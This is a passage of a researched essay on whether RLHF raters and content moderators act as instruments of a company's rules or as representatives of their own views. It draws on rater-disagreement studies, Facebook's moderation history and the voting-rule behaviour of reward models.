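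Those mistakes could be common. If four raters all wanted the same thing but each picked the wrong response 12% of the time, they would split on about 40% of pairs, close to MultiPref's 39%. Mistakes are a less convincing explanation when one rater finds the first response significantly better and another finds the second significantly better. That happened in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

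The list also describes how the responses differed, which may not be why the raters chose as they did. A rater who picked the short answer about jewellery may always prefer short answers, or may have noticed the length only because the two answers were otherwise alike. Three of the researchers assigned causes to another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

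If the preference is stable, the rater's taste helps to shape the model, which fits the weaker form of the constituent view but gives little support to the stronger form. A developer may want to know how many users like short answers, but few people would claim a right to have their views on bullet points represented. Disagreements about safety refusals are more serious, but they were much rarer than disagreements about length.

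### Inferring each rater's rules from the labels

Collecting raters' reasons is slow, and raters may think of those reasons only after choosing a label. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out raters' rules from their labels alone. They used DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations between a chatbot and users trying to provoke it. For every conversation, the same 123 people judged whether the chatbot's response was safe.

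A language model first recorded which features each conversation contained, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. An algorithm then searched for rules, which were combinations of features that predicted when a particular rater would answer "unsafe". The researchers did the same with labels from safety experts and looked for rules that the algorithm found for a rater but not for the experts.

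Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. They had misread the task, which was to judge only the chatbot. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both responses safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to ambiguity.

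Repeated items would not reveal that a rater has misread the task, because the rater will probably misread it the same way again. The developer could catch the mistake with a test item in which the user is abusive and the chatbot's reply is faultless.

The researchers also compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice. The chatbot talked kindly about nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a college education objected when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, but those with a high school education or less did not.

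These differences may reflect values or beliefs. A graduate who objects to the tea may care more about caution, or may think the cough is more likely to be serious. Oesterling and colleagues say that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why, and they don't claim that age or education caused the differences.

The researchers tested the method mostly on language models acting as raters. The rules it inferred matched 71% to 83% of the labels from five models. When they told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the inferred rules reflected the difference. People may follow rules less neatly than models do. The method also lets a feature count only towards "unsafe", so it can't identify what reassures a rater.

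### Raters who disagree with themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost random answers. They seemed to have no opinion and to be answering anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this happens in RLHF too, and divide raters' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it.
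- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as confusion about the task.
- A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across different wordings.

PRISM is a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person scored an identical response to an identical prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

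The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine view that hadn't fully formed. In one case of constructed preference, a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. In one of the artifacts, a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words received 91 and then 50.

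The totals are harder to interpret than the three scores for the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so we can't convert the 44 cases into a rate. They report conflicting scores for 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 20%, but in about half of those 136 the chatbot had given a different response, which might deserve a different score.

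The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly have preferences about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or tasks such as creative writing. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

In PluriHarms, another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of prompts that one researcher had judged equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. A rater might reasonably see a difference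 that the researcher did not.

A simpler explanation is that these people weren't paying attention. If so, their inconsistency is a mistake that clearer tasks and better checks should mostly remove. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear items consistently, and that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content, which random lapses would not explain.

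Their first point is stronger, though they don't give separate figures for the attentive raters. The second is compatible with inattention, since people have little reason to concentrate on a greeting. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* partly supports their reply. It removed failed attention checks and other abnormal answers from its main data, yet people still often changed their choices after three days. The checks applied to the first round of judgments, so lapses in the second round could explain some of the changes.

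The cause hardly matters for the greeting, because a score is equally uninformative whether the rater isn't reading or doesn't care. It matters more for the answer about Kanye West, where reading more carefully might not make the score stable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such unstable answers can still be useful. If a rater prefers one response 75% of the time, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference.

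### One disputed pair and four tests

A prompt in MultiPref asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other suggests some methods. Suppose a developer's guidelines say "Choose the more helpful response unless it is harmful", and 12 raters split six to six.

The developer first looks for mistakes. It confirms that the raters got the test items with obvious answers right and asks them to reread the pair. One rater who chose the list of methods had pressed the wrong button, so the split becomes seven to five against the list.

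To find out who has a settled preference, the developer shows raters the pair twice more over the next month, changing the order of the responses. Three raters change their answer at least once, two who had rejected the list and one who had chosen it. Without them, the split is five to four. A rater choosing at random would give the same answer all three times a quarter of the time, so the developer may have missed a fourth rater with no settled preference.

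The developer then asks the remaining nine what they think "harmful" covers. Two of the four who chose the list thought it meant only harm to people. When the developer explains that animals count, both switch, and the split becomes seven to two.

The last two raters had understood that animals count. They think a light tap on the nose is a fair way to train a dog and that a lecture won't help its owner. They are just as permissive on pairs about spray bottles and shock collars, so their answers seem to follow from a settled outlook. The developer could still ask whether they would change their minds if a vet told them tapping makes dogs anxious. If they would, they differ from the others more about facts than values.

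Only these two raters give the constituent view much support. A developer that collected one label for the pair would not have known they existed, and would have been equally likely to record either answer.

### When clarifying a rule means choosing between values

Telling raters that animals count changed two of their answers, but it was not a neutral clarification. Someone who reads "harmful" as "harmful to people" may have misunderstood what the developer meant, or may think that harm to animals matters less. Oesterling and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a principle about encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which no one can clarify without choosing among different ideas of equality.

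In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 model responses to invented messages about mental health, after a 90-minute training session on a detailed rubric. Their agreement across the eight criteria ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The experts agreed least about whether responses made the limits of an AI model clear. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 on this criterion, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, Expert C said that a response earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Expert C was worried that a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or what other help they have.

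Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but a developer could remove most of it from the scores by adding a rule to the rubric that no response gets more than 2 unless it states that it comes from an AI. A and C would then probably give similar scores. The developer would be clarifying a vague criterion, but also adopting C's view of what a chatbot owes to a stranger.

Harvey and colleagues list ambiguity and subjectivity as separate sources of disagreement, but they recommend better instructions and a more refined set of categories for both. These remedies suit a prescriptive project, but in a descriptive one a stricter rubric will hide what the psychiatrists think.

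The developer can learn more by asking raters both what the rule requires and what it ought to require. If A and C disagree only about what it requires, each should be content with any clear ruling. If they disagree about what it ought to require, as their interviews suggest, one of them will follow the ruling while thinking it wrong. The developer has to ask before it issues a ruling, because afterwards their labels will agree whichever kind of disagreement they had.

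## What content moderation shows about judgment under detailed policy

Facebook's moderators have often had to follow rulings they thought were wrong. Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, describes a contractor in Phoenix (pseudonym Miguel) who saw the statement that autistic people should be sterilized. Miguel found it offensive but left it up, because Facebook's hate speech rules protected race and gender, not autism. He would have had to remove the same statement about men.

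Content moderators decide which posts a social media company removes. Their work is the longest trial so far of something like the instrument view, because companies have paid people for more than a decade to apply detailed rules about speech and have checked whether they do. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) counts about 15,000 moderators for Facebook and Instagram, most of them working for outside contractors. Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's policy team, told Barrett that her team wrote its rules to leave moderators as little discretion as possible.

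### From one page to a rulebook

In 2009 a team of 12 people moderated Facebook from a single page of rules. One of them, Dave Willner, told Barrett that they deleted "things like Hitler and naked people" and anything else that made them feel bad in the stomach. This worked fairly well at first. Most users and most moderators were American students or recent graduates.

As Facebook grew and hired moderators abroad, Willner replaced the page with a document of about 15,000 words. He has explained that forty college students told to delete racist speech wouldn't agree on what was racist, so the new rules described things that a moderator could see. To decide whether a threat of violence was credible, for example, moderators checked for a time, place, method and target, and had to remove a post that gave three of the four. By 2018 the rule against glorifying violence came with a list of 18 specific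 types of content, including visible internal organs and burning people, according to a note by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released among its emails.

An early episode in India suggests why Facebook wanted such lists. A group of new moderators had a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, but the last item told them to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two they were taking down pictures of open-mouthed kissing, according to Jud Hoffman, who managed Facebook's global policy at the time. That one vague item was enough to bring in the moderators' own standards. The episode fits what Röttger and colleagues found when they gave raters only a short definition of hate speech, though it wasn't a controlled experiment.

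Caplan interviewed people at 10 platforms for *Content or Context Moderation?*, which calls Facebook's approach "industrial" because one team writes the rules and a separate, much larger team enforces them. At smaller companies such as Vimeo and Medium, the same small group tends to do both, while Reddit and Wikimedia rely on volunteers. Caplan finds that each approach trades attention to context against consistency. InstructGPT's 40 raters, who could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, worked under an arrangement more like that of the small companies, whereas a developer that buys ratings from several vendors is more like Facebook.

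### How a moderator reaches a decision

Miguel judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. He had to decide whether a post broke a rule and then choose the correct reason from a list. Rightly removing a post but giving the wrong reason counted as an error.

Besides the public Community Standards, Facebook's moderators used longer internal guidelines and a 15,000-word commentary on hard questions, which Facebook later merged into the internal guidelines. Official changes usually arrived every other Wednesday. Smaller ones came almost daily on an internal version of Facebook, which didn't always show posts in chronological order. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of their feed. After events such as the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers would tell moderators to remove a video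 and then, a few hours later, to leave it up.

Two moderators could disagree because each was faithfully applying a different version of the rules. The same could happen in any rating project whose guidelines change during the work, as InstructGPT's did. Someone who looked only at the labels might blame careless raters or an unclear rule.

A moderator who was unsure could ask a more experienced colleague, and some questions went up to Facebook. But every moderator Newton asked about this said that managers at Cognizant, the contractor in Phoenix, discouraged sending questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying their client. So Cognizant's staff sometimes made up the rule. When the standards didn't explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, a team leader announced that pictures of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin.

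That ruling was as precise as anything in the official guidelines, and moderators who followed it would have agreed with one another. But it came from neither Facebook's policy team nor the moderators who applied it. The instrument and constituent views both tend to overlook the contractor between the developer and the raters. When a developer hires raters through a vendor, the vendor's trainers and team leaders may fill many of the gaps in the guidelines.

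### What the accuracy scores measured

Each week, auditors at Cognizant checked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions, and Facebook's own employees checked some of the auditors' work. The Phoenix site's accuracy was about 92%, below the 95% target. Barrett reports a general goal of 98% for Facebook's sites. Two moderators in Dublin said they lost their jobs when their scores fell to the mid-90s.

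Samples this small make individual moderators' scores unreliable. If auditors check 50 decisions a week, three errors lower a moderator's score to 94%. A moderator whose decisions match the auditors' 97% of the time would still have three or more errors in about one week out of five.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with an auditor. Miguel called the number fake because a decision to allow an obvious heroin sale would count as correct if the auditor allowed it too. Chance agreement is also high when most posts are harmless, and a policy manager in Phoenix told Newton that most of what moderators saw was very mild. If nine in ten posts broke no rule, 92% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.56, well below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues' raters reached with a similar percentage.

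Moderators often contested the auditors' verdicts, and called this "getting the point back". Christopher Gray, who worked in Dublin, removed a picture of a baby with closed eyes and limp arms and an adult's foot on its chest because he took it to show a violent death. The auditor didn't think there was enough evidence that the baby was dead, marked Gray's decision as an error and put the picture back. They disagreed about whether the baby was dead, which the picture left uncertain, rather than about what the rule meant. A more detailed rule about violent deaths wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

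Clifford Jeudy, a moderator in Tampa, estimated that he got two thirds of his "errors" overturned. That is one person's recollection, but if auditors reversed their decisions close to that often, they can't have been judging moderators by a settled standard.

Even so, audits discourage moderators from following their own views. A moderator who may lose their job over three disagreements in 50 has good reason to consider what the auditor will think. This makes moderators more like instruments, primarily of the auditor, and of Facebook's policy team only to the extent that the auditor understands what the team wants.

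### What went wrong in 49 posts

Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that, depending on the type of content, reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. Barrett infers 300,000 errors a day, assuming that moderators reviewed all three million posts reported daily. Zuckerberg's note gives the number reviewed as more than two million, which would mean about 200,000 errors. Both totals are rough because the error rate varied with the type of content.

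In 2017, the investigative newsroom ProPublica asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 posts. They came from more than 900 that readers had sent in, mostly people who thought Facebook had wrongly left hate speech up. Facebook admitted that its reviewers had made mistakes on 22 posts and defended its decisions on 19. Six more posts broke the rules, but no reviewer had judged them, because users had flagged them incorrectly or the author had deleted them. Facebook said it lacked the information to respond about the other two. Its public reply, Osofsky's *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*, gives a total of 28 violations, which seems to combine the 22 mistakes with the six posts that nobody had judged.

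Since the posts came from people with complaints, the figure of 22 out of 49 can't be used to estimate how often reviewers were wrong in general. The individual cases are more useful. Reviewers removed a comment that said "Death to the Muslims" but left up a picture with a caption saying that the only good Muslim is a dead one. Facebook's rules prohibited both, so leaving the picture up was a mistake.

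The decisions that Facebook defended are better evidence for the instrument view. One concerned a photograph that mocked a Black man with stereotypes about food. Facebook said it could stay because neither the picture nor the text contained a specific attack on a protected group. By that standard, a reviewer who removed it as racist would have been wrong. The rules in training documents that ProPublica had published earlier that year protected white men but not Black children, because race and sex were protected categories and age was not. Few moderators would have drawn that line if Facebook had left them to their own judgment. Facebook added age to the list after the article appeared.

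Zuckerberg blamed the vast majority of mistakes on errors in enforcing the nuances of Facebook's policies, not on disagreement about what the policies should be. If so, most moderators were trying to apply the company's rules, whatever they thought of them. But his examples of nuance involve different kinds of judgment. A moderator who confuses a paintball gun with a real one makes a factual error, whereas deciding whether someone is repeating a slur to condemn it takes interpretation, and two careful people may disagree.

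It also isn't always clear that a post had a right answer before Facebook reconsidered it. NPR flagged nearly 200 posts that could count as hate speech and found Facebook's rulings inconsistent. It called many of the rulings mistakes because Facebook changed its position in dozens of cases. Some were plain errors, such as missed calls for violence. In other cases, the rules may have left the answer open until someone more senior chose one. The people reconsidering a post may also have had its full context, which the moderators typically couldn't see.

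### Cases that outran the rules

In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph from the Vietnam War in which a naked nine-year-old girl runs from an explosion. The picture fell under Facebook's rules against nudity and child exploitation as plainly as Fuller's memorial truck falls under a rule against vehicles. After a public outcry, Facebook restored it and created an exception for newsworthy content, which meant moderators had to decide what was newsworthy.

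Facebook's exceptions could be very specific. "I hate all men" broke the rules, but in January 2019 Facebook told moderators to make allowances for recent romantic upheaval, so "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" could stay. Moderators still had to judge whether a break-up was recent enough. Facebook also had to exempt the Declaration of Independence after a moderator removed an excerpt containing "Indian savages".

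The number of posts makes such cases unavoidable. Gillespie notes in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (2018) that a one-in-a-million event happened 500 times a day at Twitter. A rulebook that settled all but one in a million cases would still have left 500 posts a day for someone to decide, as we would expect from the open texture of rules.

Companies added rules for reasons besides filling gaps. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that they also wanted to ban or permit particular kinds of speech, suit particular communities and make enforcement more consistent. So the length of a rulebook is a poor measure of how often its earlier versions failed.

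Much of the discretion moved from moderators to other people. Bickert's team of more than 100 amended the rules. In 2020 Facebook named the first members of an Oversight Board, outsiders who hear selected appeals and advise on policy. By the end of 2025 the company, now called Meta, had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The board's decisions can't show how often moderators make mistakes, because the board hears only a few chosen cases.

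### Looser rules and automated review since 2025

After Meta had spent years adding rules, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that its error rates were "still too high", according to Slashdot's *Meta Says It's Mistakenly Moderating Too Much*. In January 2025 the company announced that it would allow more speech and proactively search only for the most serious violations.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a worldwide figure for precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and says that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% since January.

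A fall in mistakes doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. A company that removes 1,000 posts with 90% precision makes 100 mistakes. If it removes only 100 posts with the same precision, it makes 10, a 90% drop. Meta did remove much less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that removals of hateful content on Facebook fell to 3.4 million in early 2025, the lowest figure since 2018. Precision also ignores harmful posts that stay up, which were the main complaint of ProPublica's readers. The measure covers automated decisions as well as human ones, so it can't show how well moderators follow the rules.

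Since then, Meta has replaced many of the moderators. AI did about half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that the 90% target applies to specific formats. Meta says its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

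Some of Meta's employees are less impressed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Both accounts could be accurate, because an average over all posts can improve while decisions about sarcasm in a less common language get worse.

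It also matters who decides what counts as a mistake. To calculate precision, Meta has people label samples of its decisions, sometimes with two people checking the same sample and a third breaking ties, so human judgment still sets the standard there. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is starting to use AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. If similar models remove posts and check for missed violations, they may miss the same ones.

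Meta's ability to replace moderators with machines doesn't prove that they were only instruments. House sellers can dismiss an agent who has used excellent judgment, and one of Meta's employees described human reviewers as "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions. The company had treated moderators as replaceable long before it had the machines. Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation, told Barrett that companies gave a critical job to their most precarious workers to achieve "plausible deniability". A developer that hires raters through vendors can likewise control their work closely and still distance itself from them when something goes wrong.

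### How far the comparison applies to raters

Moderators and raters both apply a company's standards at speed, but their decisions have different effects:

| | Content moderator | Rater comparing responses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual question | Does this post break a rule, and which one? | Which response is better? |
| Effect of one decision | One post stays up or comes down | A very small change to a model that talks to many people |
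| Who may notice a bad decision | The person who wrote or reported the post | Usually nobody, unless another rater judges the same pair |
| How the company can fix it | Reverse the decision and amend the rule | Remove the label before training, or train the model again |

A moderator's question is narrower, more like the ones Sparrow's raters answered about single rules. If moderators with huge rulebooks and weekly audits still decided wrongly in more than one case in ten on some types of content, raters with a broader question and shorter guidelines probably have to rely more on their own judgment. The comparison isn't quite fair to raters, though, because they usually see the whole conversation and may have more than 30 seconds to decide.

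One odd rating may have little effect among thousands of others, but habits that many raters share can affect a model, and they are harder to correct than a moderator's mistakes. When Facebook removes someone's photograph, that person can see that it is gone and complain, and enough complaints may change the rule. A user who gets an evasive answer about a child's fever can also complain, but can't know whether ratings caused the answer, or which ones. The developer might fix the answer in later training without ever finding the gap in its guidelines.

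Appeals haven't always helped Facebook's users much either. When ProPublica ran its test, the company had no formal process for appealing such decisions. Of the hundreds of readers who sent in posts, only one said Facebook had reversed a decision in response to feedback.

Looking only at individual posts can also exaggerate the difference between the two jobs. The legal scholar evelyn douek, interviewed by Hendrix (2022), has criticized the standard picture of moderation as a bureaucracy that applies rules to one case at a time and then hears appeals. Zuckerberg's note, by contrast, describes an AI system that Facebook trained to detect posts close to breaking the rules so that fewer people would see them. People whose posts were affected might never find out, and a right to appeal against removal would not help them. This system resembles a reward model, since both score material that no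 person has reviewed.

Facebook never treated its moderators as representatives of its users, however many gaps in its rules they filled. When it wanted decisions from people outside its control, it set up the Oversight Board and invited legal scholars, human rights experts and former officials to join. Facebook created the board and pays for it, which limits its independence. Still, the members would meet one of Coyne's two conditions for raters, since the company deliberately gave them authority, but not the other, since they were not chosen as a representative sample of the public.

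## Whether aggregation and filtering put the developer back in charge

Facebook could reverse any moderator's decision, and a language model's developer has at least as much power over its raters' labels. It chooses which raters to keep, which labels to train on, how to combine them and whether to release the finished model. So a developer could admit that its guidelines have gaps, which raters may have filled, and still claim the result as its own because it was free to throw away their answers.

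Under what Coyne calls extension, a developer may overrule any label it disagrees with. But it must first notice the disagreement, and it usually collects far more labels than its staff can read.

### What each control can correct

A developer can intervene at roughly six points between hiring raters and releasing a model:

| Control | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Screening applicants | People who misunderstand the task or judge very differently from the developer | Differences on topics that the test left out |
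| Gold labels | Raters who grow careless or misread a clear rule | Errors on questions that the developer has never answered |
| Removing outliers | Random clicking and unusual misreadings | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Majority vote | Slips that raters make independently | Shared habits and evenly divided opinion |
| Weighting | Too many raters of one kind, or too many items on one topic | The absence of views that nobody in the pool holds |
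| Final evaluation | Faults that appear in the test prompts | Rare faults, and those that the evaluators also overlook |

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 items a developer sends to raters have gold labels, so it can check 1% of the raters' labels directly. This measures overall quality fairly well. If raters match 84% of the gold labels, and those items resemble the rest, the true rate is probably between 81% and 87%. But about 7,900 of the other 49,500 labels differ from the developer's own choices, and it doesn't know which ones.

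The check is much weaker for individual raters. If 50 people share the work equally, each sees about ten gold items. A rater who matches the developer only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight right. A topic that comes up once in 200 items will appear in only two or three of the roughly 500 gold items. Developers also tend to choose clear cases for these checks, as DeepMind did for Sparrow, because a disputed case makes an unfair test. Developers therefore learn least from gold labels about the cases in which raters have the most discretion.

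Majority votes correct independent errors but make shared ones more common. Suppose raters share a habit, such as favouring long answers, and so each chooses the answer the developer would choose only 40% of the time on some type of question. A majority of three then chooses it 35% of the time. Removing outliers can make this worse. If four raters think a feverish baby can wait until morning and the fifth, a nurse, disagrees, the filter discards the nurse's rating.

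Final evaluation tests the whole model, but only on a limited set of prompts. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of turning up in a test of 1,000 conversations. A developer that finds a fault can refuse to release the model, but still has to work out which labels, if any, caused the fault.

### Filtering can change the standard

Removing unreliable raters can change what the remaining labels favour. Removing inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that these raters were more lenient, with the less consistent half giving harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. A developer that filters for consistency may therefore end up with a stricter standard of harm, whether or not it wanted one.

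Part of this link may be arithmetical. A rater who scores every prompt above 85 can't be very inconsistent, so the filter may keep people who rate everything as harmful as well as people who judge carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so the developer cannot simply use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. It has to identify them from their answers, and by then it can also see how removing them would change the result. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers could abuse such "corrections" to get rid of inconvenient feedback. A developer with several defensible filters could pick the one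 whose result it liked.

### A voting rule inside the reward model

Even a developer that removes no raters has to turn many people's labels into one score per response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. The reward model doesn't receive the raters' identities, so it treats their pooled labels as if they expressed one set of preferences.

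Suppose a user asks a political question and the model writes three responses. A takes a side, B sets out both sides, and C sets out both sides at tedious length. Of 100 raters, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. If everyone judges every pair, the responses win this many comparisons:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
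| B | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| C | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

A majority of raters prefers A to B, but B wins more comparisons overall, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks B first. Bradley and Terry's formula puts B's score about 0.53 above A's, and A's about 0.99 above C's. The reward model predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, but only 45% do. Because it gives each response a single score, it can't match all three results, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

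Without C, A would have won by 55 to 45. C is nearly a copy of B, and every rater ranks it directly below B, so B wins only because the model also wrote a worse version of it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models often produce many variants of the same answer, so the outcome can depend on how many variants of each the developer happened to sample. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but someone still has to define which responses count as close.

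B is a defensible winner, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours answers that most people can accept over answers that divide them, and that its critics think this rewards blandness. A developer might want bland answers to political questions.

Many developers, however, take a majority vote on each pair before training. A then wins both of its contests and comes first, as it would under another voting rule, Copeland's. The same 100 rankings can therefore put either A or B first, depending on how an engineer prepares the data.

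The proof about Borda count assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a finding that RLHF respects majorities when only one rater labels each comparison, as was usual at OpenAI, but each "majority" is then one person. If a different randomly chosen rater judged each of the three pairs, A would win both of its comparisons 30% of the time and B would win both of its comparisons 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels would form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

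Siththaranjan and colleagues add that Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If 36 of A's 55 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 109 and A would win with 110. Few raters know enough about one another's answers to try this. If they did, gold labels probably wouldn't catch them, because a developer has little reason to set an official answer for two responses as similar as B and C.

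### Close votes and firm scores

In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored one response well above the other even when raters were split, although a close split should produce only a small gap. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed. It was still 1.34 points when some raters strongly favoured one response and others strongly favoured the other.

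Reward models trained on every rater's label also failed to separate disputed pairs from agreed ones, so majority voting doesn't fully explain the failure. When Zhang and colleagues used the gap between the two responses' scores to pick out disputed pairs, standard reward models did slightly worse than chance. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better than chance, and most were about as good as standard models at predicting which response raters preferred.

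Later training can widen even a small gap between raters' preferences. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the model's odds of writing one response rather than another by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between their scores. The developer sets β, and a larger β lets the model move further from where it started. A 55 to 45 split among raters corresponds to a Δ of about 0.2. If the model was equally likely to write either response before training, it writes the more popular one 55% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 10 and 98% when β is 20. An engineer who adjusts β to get better answers also determines how often users see the less popular one.

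Fitting a reward model can also override individual labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave a higher score to the response the rater had rejected. Even if a pair has only one label, labels on thousands of similar pairs can outweigh it.

Some of the overruled labels were probably mistakes. Revel and colleagues compared the reward model with an earlier version not trained on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Correcting such mistakes may be useful, but nobody at the developer chose which labels to overrule.

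### Whether a default counts as a decision

Halpern and colleagues object that the usual account of reward modelling treats reconciling raters' opinions as a technical detail. A developer's training formula may rank B above A even though most raters preferred A. If nobody at the developer knew this would happen, it is odd to say that the developer decided B was better, and just as odd to say that the raters did.

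A defender of the developer's case can reply that organisations are responsible for the many decisions they make by default. A council, for example, is answerable for a junction without traffic lights even if no councillor has ever thought about it. That seems right about responsibility, but the instrument view also requires the labels to reflect the developer's judgment, and an organisation has no judgment about a question it has never considered.

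Developers now have less excuse for overlooking the rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) matches common training formulas to voting rules, and *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers replacement formulas, including one for Copeland's rule. A developer that compares these options and keeps the default has decided how to settle disagreements, but it still hasn't decided between A and B.

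Once the labels are collected, some options are no longer open to the developer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 students each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information, and 20 each gain 10 points. Showing it would do 200 points of good and 80 of harm, but the students would vote against it by 80 to 20.

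Changing the voting rule wouldn't reliably help, because comparisons don't record how much each student cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe research that recovers some of the missing information from a second comparison by each rater, or from the time a rater took to answer. The developer has to decide to collect these data before the raters start work.

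### How much these choices change a model

To compare the effects of raters and rules, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts related to gender, on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained seven open models with Direct Preference Optimization, varying whose ratings they used and how they handled disagreement. Every method reduced toxicity, but by very different amounts:

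| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, which is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority. In this study the researchers' choice of rule had more effect than the choice between male and female raters, which supports the developer's case. But changing the group of raters while keeping the same definitions and training method still produced a measurably different model, as the weaker constituent view predicts.

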